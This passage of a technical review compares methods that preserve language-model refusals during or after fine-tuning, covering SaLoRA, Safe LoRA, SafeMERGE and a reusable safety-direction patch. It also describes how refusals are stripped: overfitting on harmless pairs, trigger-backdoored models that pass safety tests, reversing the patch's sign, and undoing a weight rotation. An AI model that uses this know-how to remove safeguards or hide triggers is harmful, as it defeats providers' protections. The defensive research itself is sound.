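Poison ratios also don't account for attacks that contain no harmful text. Li, Liu and colleagues reproduced one such attack, which overfits a model to ten harmless question-and-answer pairs. Refusals fell from 74% to 6% on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and from 100% to 22% on Qwen3-4B-Instruct. *GradShield* (2026) cites a similar result with 100 unusual examples picked from harmless datasets. Screening the data for harmful content would catch neither attack. GuardSpace's projector shouldn't depend on whether the training examples look harmful, but its developers tested it only on ordinary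 task data and openly harmful examples.

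## What each approach requires of the model provider

Only someone who controls the training run can constrain its updates. Repairing the model afterwards requires the fine-tuned weights and usually the aligned model's weights too. Who controls training and who has access to the weights depends on how a company releases its model.

| Method | Base weights | Calibration data | Separately tuned model | New training code | Extra work per customer | Settings to tune |
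|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaLoRA | No | About 300 harmful prompts with refusals | No | Yes | Starting point from the customer's data | Protected directions, task directions |
| GuardSpace | No | A few hundred harmful prompts | No | Yes | None before training | Eigenvalue cutoff, adapter size |
| WSR-Tune | No | Harmful prompts with refusals | No | Yes | None before training | Share of entries frozen |
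| SPF | No | One refusal | No | Yes | Filtering every gradient | Number of directions |
| AsFT | Yes | None | No | Yes | Penalty at every step | Penalty strength |
| Safe LoRA | Yes | None | No | No | Projection | Threshold |
| CSULoRA | Yes | None | No | No | Splitting and shrinking the update | Two fixed numbers |
| Averaging | No | None | No | No | One weighted sum | Merging weight |
| RESTA | No | About 100 harmful questions with compliant answers | Yes, tuned to comply | No | One addition | Strength |
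| LSSF | No | 500 harmful answers, 128 refusals | Yes, tuned to comply | No | One addition | Entropy share, direction weight |
| SafeMERGE | Yes | 500 to 1,000 harmful prompts with safe answers | Yes, tuned to refuse | No | Similarity test and merge | Threshold, merging weight |

Every method in the table also needs the aligned weights. Much of the preparation depends only on the aligned model, so a provider can do it once and reuse it for every customer. This applies to GuardSpace's projector, WSR-Tune's rotation, RESTA's safety vector and SafeMERGE's safe partner.

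### Computing time, memory and testing

Li and colleagues timed SaLoRA on one pass over Alpaca, using a single Nvidia A100 processor. Preparation took about seven minutes and training took 2.98 hours, compared with 2.95 hours of training for plain LoRA, so the whole job took about 5% longer with SaLoRA. The provider has to repeat part of the preparation for each customer, because the adapter's starting point depends on the customer's data.

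SaLoRA also doubles the storage for each adapter. It subtracts the starting adapter from the frozen weights, so the provider must save that adapter along with the trained one. The extra storage is small, since most published adapters take up only tens of megabytes.

WSR-Tune is more demanding. Kim and colleagues needed 9 minutes 31 seconds on a newer B200 processor to compute the rotation for Llama-2-7B-Chat, then 39 minutes 8 seconds to train for three epochs on GSM8K. The rotation adds 24% to the first customer's training time and nothing for later customers. They don't report times for ordinary full fine-tuning or for computing the gradient scores, so the method's total overhead is unclear.

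Memory is probably the bigger obstacle. Training with WSR-Tune peaked at 96 GB, and because the method changes the full weights, the provider has to keep a separate copy of the model for every customer. The adapter version took about a third as much total time and 55% as much memory.

Repairing weights after fine-tuning takes much less time than constraining updates during training. The faster version of Safe LoRA's projection matrix takes only milliseconds to compute. Hsu and colleagues keep the alignment matrices on disk and load them onto the GPU one layer at a time, so the repair doesn't need memory for two full models.

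SafeMERGE can run on an ordinary processor once the safe partner exists. The *SafeMERGE* paper describes the computation as proportional to the number of adapter weights, but that leaves out multiplying each update by the alignment matrix. For a rank-8 adapter on a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, this multiplication takes about 270 million operations. The 64 adapters in Llama-2 take about 17 billion, which an ordinary processor can finish in seconds.

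Testing probably takes longer than any of these repairs. To choose Safe LoRA's threshold, a provider has to generate and grade new answers for each value it tries, then check task accuracy. Copying a published threshold is risky because they range from 0.3 in Kim and colleagues' tests to 0.75 in the *SafeMERGE* paper. SafeMERGE's own threshold and merging weight affect each other, so the provider has to tune them together.

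### A company that fine-tunes closed models for customers

By January 2024, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon all let customers fine-tune their models or had announced plans to, according to Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (2024). With a closed model, customers upload their data and never handle the weights. The provider holds the base and aligned weights, runs the training and can test the result before release, so it can use any method in the table.

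A provider that runs fine-tuning on its own servers can enforce either approach, since customers can't remove GuardSpace's projector from a training run or refuse a repair. But customers still choose the data, and sometimes that is enough to get around a constraint. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, a model with its first 18 layers frozen still learned to answer harmful requests through changes to its other layers.

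A constraint applies to every fine-tuning job, including those from honest customers that would have done no damage, while the company can limit repairs to models that fail a safety test.

Tests can miss a harmful model, however. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns that an attacker can upload innocuous-looking data and get a model that behaves well in testing but reveals dangerous abilities when given a secret trigger. The company would have no reason to repair that model. A training constraint would still apply to it, although GuardSpace's developers haven't tested their method against hidden triggers.

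#### What the services say they do

Microsoft documents two safety checks for fine-tuning on its Azure service. Before training, the service screens the data, and the job fails if the data contains harmful content above a set severity. The customer receives a list of the categories of harmful content found, pays nothing for the failed job, and can correct the data and try again. After training, the service tests the new model for harmful answers before the customer can deploy it.

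OpenAI also tests fine-tuned models for safety. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on its developer forum, a customer reported that a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini had failed the tests. The training data was questions about data analysis, with plans as answers. The customer then retrained on an older dataset that had passed, using the same random seed and settings, and that model failed too. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update and that customers could soon retry their rejected jobs. Evidently, changes at OpenAI can affect whether a model passes, as can the customer's data.

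*Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* lists the same two kinds of check and adds a third, moderation of conversations while the model is in use. None of these safeguards constrains an update or repairs the weights. Some services may still do one or the other, since Google, Amazon and others have their own procedures, and a company might use a method without disclosing it. Fraser and colleagues suspected OpenAI of using undisclosed safeguards after fine-tuning made GPT-4o-mini less harmful.

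Both approaches could cover gaps in the documented checks. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide requires at least ten training examples, and the overfitting attack needed only ten harmless question-and-answer pairs. Neither a constraint nor a repair depends on recognizing such a dataset as harmful. If a model fails the later safety test, the company can also repair the weights, test again and release the model if it passes, instead of rejecting it.

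### A developer who releases open weights

A developer such as Meta holds the base and aligned weights of its open models, but after release it doesn't run its users' training, see their data or test most of the models they make. So it can only make constraints and repairs easier to use.

The simplest step for a provider is to publish the base model alongside the aligned one. Safe LoRA, CSULoRA, AsFT and SafeMERGE all need both. Li and colleagues identify this requirement as a weakness of Safe LoRA, because users can't run it if the base model is unavailable.

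The developer could also publish the safety directions. For SaLoRA, the 32 protected directions of a 4,096-wide layer amount to 131,072 numbers, about the size of a rank-16 adapter. The developer is well placed to compute them because it has the private data used to train the model to refuse, and it could publish them without releasing that data. The safe adapter that SafeMERGE merges with the user's would be similarly small. With these files and a ready-made training script, users could get the protection without collecting harmful prompts of their own.

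But the developer can't make anyone use either safeguard. A user who holds the weights can train with ordinary software and leave out the projector, or skip the repair afterwards. Releasing the model in WSR-Tune's rotated form wouldn't help, because users could recover the original weights exactly by multiplying by the transpose of the rotation. A license could require a constraint, but the developer would have no reliable way to check whether users had applied it.

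So neither approach protects open weights against someone who wants to remove the model's refusals. That would require weights that resist harmful training by themselves. Vaccine and RepNoise aim to produce such weights, but neither method helped much when Huang and colleagues trained heavily on harmful data.

### A business that fine-tunes open weights in good faith

A hospital or a software company that downloads an open model runs its own training and can test the result. It has the aligned weights and, for many model families, the base weights too. It has no reason to evade the methods in the table and can in principle use all of them, limited mainly by expertise and time.

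*SafeMERGE* is designed for such users and argues that many defenses need custom training code that is hard to combine with standard open-source libraries. Averaging and Safe LoRA avoid this problem because they work on the output of any normal training run. SaLoRA requires changes to training, but the business can fold its safety matrix into the trained adapter when saving it. The finished model then needs only a small extra calculation before it runs on standard serving software.

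Public datasets such as AdvBench and BeaverTails make calibration data easier to obtain, and Kim and colleagues got similar results from two different safety datasets. But a general dataset might not cover the refusals that matter most to a particular business. A hospital may need its model to refuse a request for a dangerous dose while still answering a doctor's question about the same drug. Its staff would probably have to write those examples themselves to calibrate and test a method.

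A business also knows its own task and can measure accuracy on it, which a fine-tuning service often can't do for a customer. The business can therefore more easily choose a threshold or merging weight, or drop a constraint that prevents the model from learning. Because it controls the whole process, it can also compare a constrained run with a repaired one before choosing between them.

### An organization that receives a finished checkpoint

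Many organizations download models that someone else has already fine-tuned. They can test the finished weights but often don't know what data or settings produced them. They can't constrain the updates from fine-tuning that has already happened, and some repairs are harder for them to apply.

An organization that can identify the aligned model from which a checkpoint came can subtract that model's weights to recover the update, even when the checkpoint has no separate adapter. Hsu and colleagues tried this with a Llama-2-7B-Chat model that had been fully fine-tuned on purely harmful data. They multiplied the difference by Safe LoRA's matrix and added the result back to the aligned weights. This lowered the harm grade from 4.71 to 1.05 and raised the chat score from 4.3 to 6.4, close to the aligned model's 6.3. However, removing nearly all of the update would have had the same effect, and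 the training data contained no useful task to preserve.

If the organization can't identify the aligned model, it can't use Safe LoRA, averaging or most of the other repairs in the table. It could still train the checkpoint briefly on a refusal, as in *Safety at One Shot*, or decide not to use the checkpoint.

#### A reusable patch for public checkpoints

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, proposed a patch that an organization can prepare before it has seen a checkpoint. They run harmful and harmless prompts through an aligned model and record the activations at the end of each prompt. In each layer, they subtract the harmless average from the harmful one and scale the result to length one, which gives a direction v. For the chosen weight matrices in that layer, the patch is

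$$\Delta W = \lambda\, v\,(v^\top W)$$

The organization computes the patch once from the aligned model and adds it to any checkpoint from the same family. For each input, the patch adds a fraction λ of what the aligned layer would have produced along the direction v. In the main version, λ is 0.2 for models with one to two billion parameters. The patch has the form of a rank-1 LoRA adapter, so standard software can attach or remove it. Finding the directions from about 6,000 prompts took one to two minutes for a model of this size on a V100, an older Nvidia GPU.

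The patch strengthens the aligned model's response to harmful prompts and relies on that being enough to restore refusals. Unlike Safe LoRA, it doesn't remove anything that fine-tuning added.

Han and Takahashi tested it on public models from Hugging Face, a large model-sharing site. The table shows average scores out of 100 for eight checkpoints in the Llama-3.2-1B family, and higher is better in every column. The "Harmless requests" column shows how often a model answers harmless prompts that may look suspicious. SafetyLock adds safety directions to the model's activations as it runs.

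| | Safety | Cyber misuse | Harmless requests | General ability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | 55.8 | 61.0 | 27.4 | 16.9 | 40.2 |
| Checkpoints, no patch | 50.9 | 56.1 | 30.0 | 7.3 | 36.1 |
| SafetyLock | 56.6 | 60.7 | 16.2 | 1.1 | 33.6 |
| RESTA | 56.7 | 58.4 | 31.6 | 6.8 | 38.4 |
| Safety Direction Adapter | 59.3 | 59.1 | 27.9 | 7.3 | 38.4 |

The patch gave the highest safety score and tied with RESTA on the overall average. RESTA left the models more willing to answer harmless requests. SafetyLock improved safety but largely worsened the other results, except on cyber misuse.

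The patch repaired less damage than it appears to in the table. One of the eight "fine-tuned" checkpoints is the pretrained base model, which never had the aligned model's safety training. Excluding that checkpoint reduces the average safety loss from 4.9 points to 3.1. A checkpoint whose makers deliberately removed its refusals scored only 1.9 points below the aligned model, so the tests may miss some of the damage. Every model received a system prompt telling it to refuse unsafe requests, and the results could be worse without one.

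The general ability column isn't very informative either. Half of the score comes from MMLU, which has four choices per question, so random guessing on it alone would contribute 12.5 points. The unpatched checkpoints averaged 7.3, presumably because many answers were in the wrong format. Han and Takahashi agree that the score is a weak measure for the small models.

The patch helped larger models less overall. On four checkpoints from the Llama-3.1-8B family, safety rose by 1.3 points and willingness to answer harmless requests fell by 4.4. On four from the Qwen3.5-27B family, safety rose by 5.6 and willingness fell by 7.6, leaving the overall average slightly lower than before the patch.

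These differences are also uncertain. Three language models judged the answers, and all three agreed on only 22.4% of them. In some comparisons, using one judge's verdict instead of the majority's changed whether the patch appeared to improve safety. The test prompts were new, but they came from the same benchmarks as the prompts used to find the directions.

#### Deploy, block or patch

Han and Takahashi describe how an organization could use the patch to decide what to do with a new checkpoint:

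1. It identifies the aligned model from which the checkpoint came.
2. It attaches the stored patch for that family.
3. It tests the checkpoint with and without the patch.
4. It deploys the better version if the results are good enough, and otherwise blocks the release or retrains the model.

They say that an organization should always run the test before a high-stakes release, and treat an untested patch as a temporary measure or an option for low-risk uses. Their results support this. Sushi-Coder, a coding model from the Qwen3-1.7B family, scored 13.8 points below its aligned model on average, and the patch recovered only 0.1 points. An organization that attached the patch and skipped the test would have deployed a model almost as damaged as before. The patch also lowered the average score of three of the eight Llama checkpoints.

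No shortcut tested was reliable. Safety notes on a model's download page were a poor guide to its behavior. Comparing the checkpoint's refusal direction with the aligned model's didn't work well either, since the two directions were nearly identical for Sushi-Coder.

The choice of harmless prompts can also change the result. The standard patch lowered one Llama checkpoint's average score by 1.8 points. When Han and Takahashi replaced the harmless calibration prompts with ordinary instructions from Alpaca, the patch instead raised the score by 0.5 points. A similar replacement helped a Qwen checkpoint, but they tried it only on these two checkpoints, which they had picked because the standard patch worked badly on them.

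An organization that deploys a patched model can keep the patch in place for people who use the model only through a chat interface. Han and Takahashi tested fixed prompts in that setting, but not automated jailbreaks designed to defeat the patch. If the organization shares the weights, anyone who downloads them can remove the patch.

Someone could also weaken refusals by reversing the patch's sign. Han and Takahashi therefore plan to review the risk of misuse before releasing their adapters. This review may not provide much protection, because anyone with the aligned weights and a few thousand public prompts can compute a similar direction in minutes.
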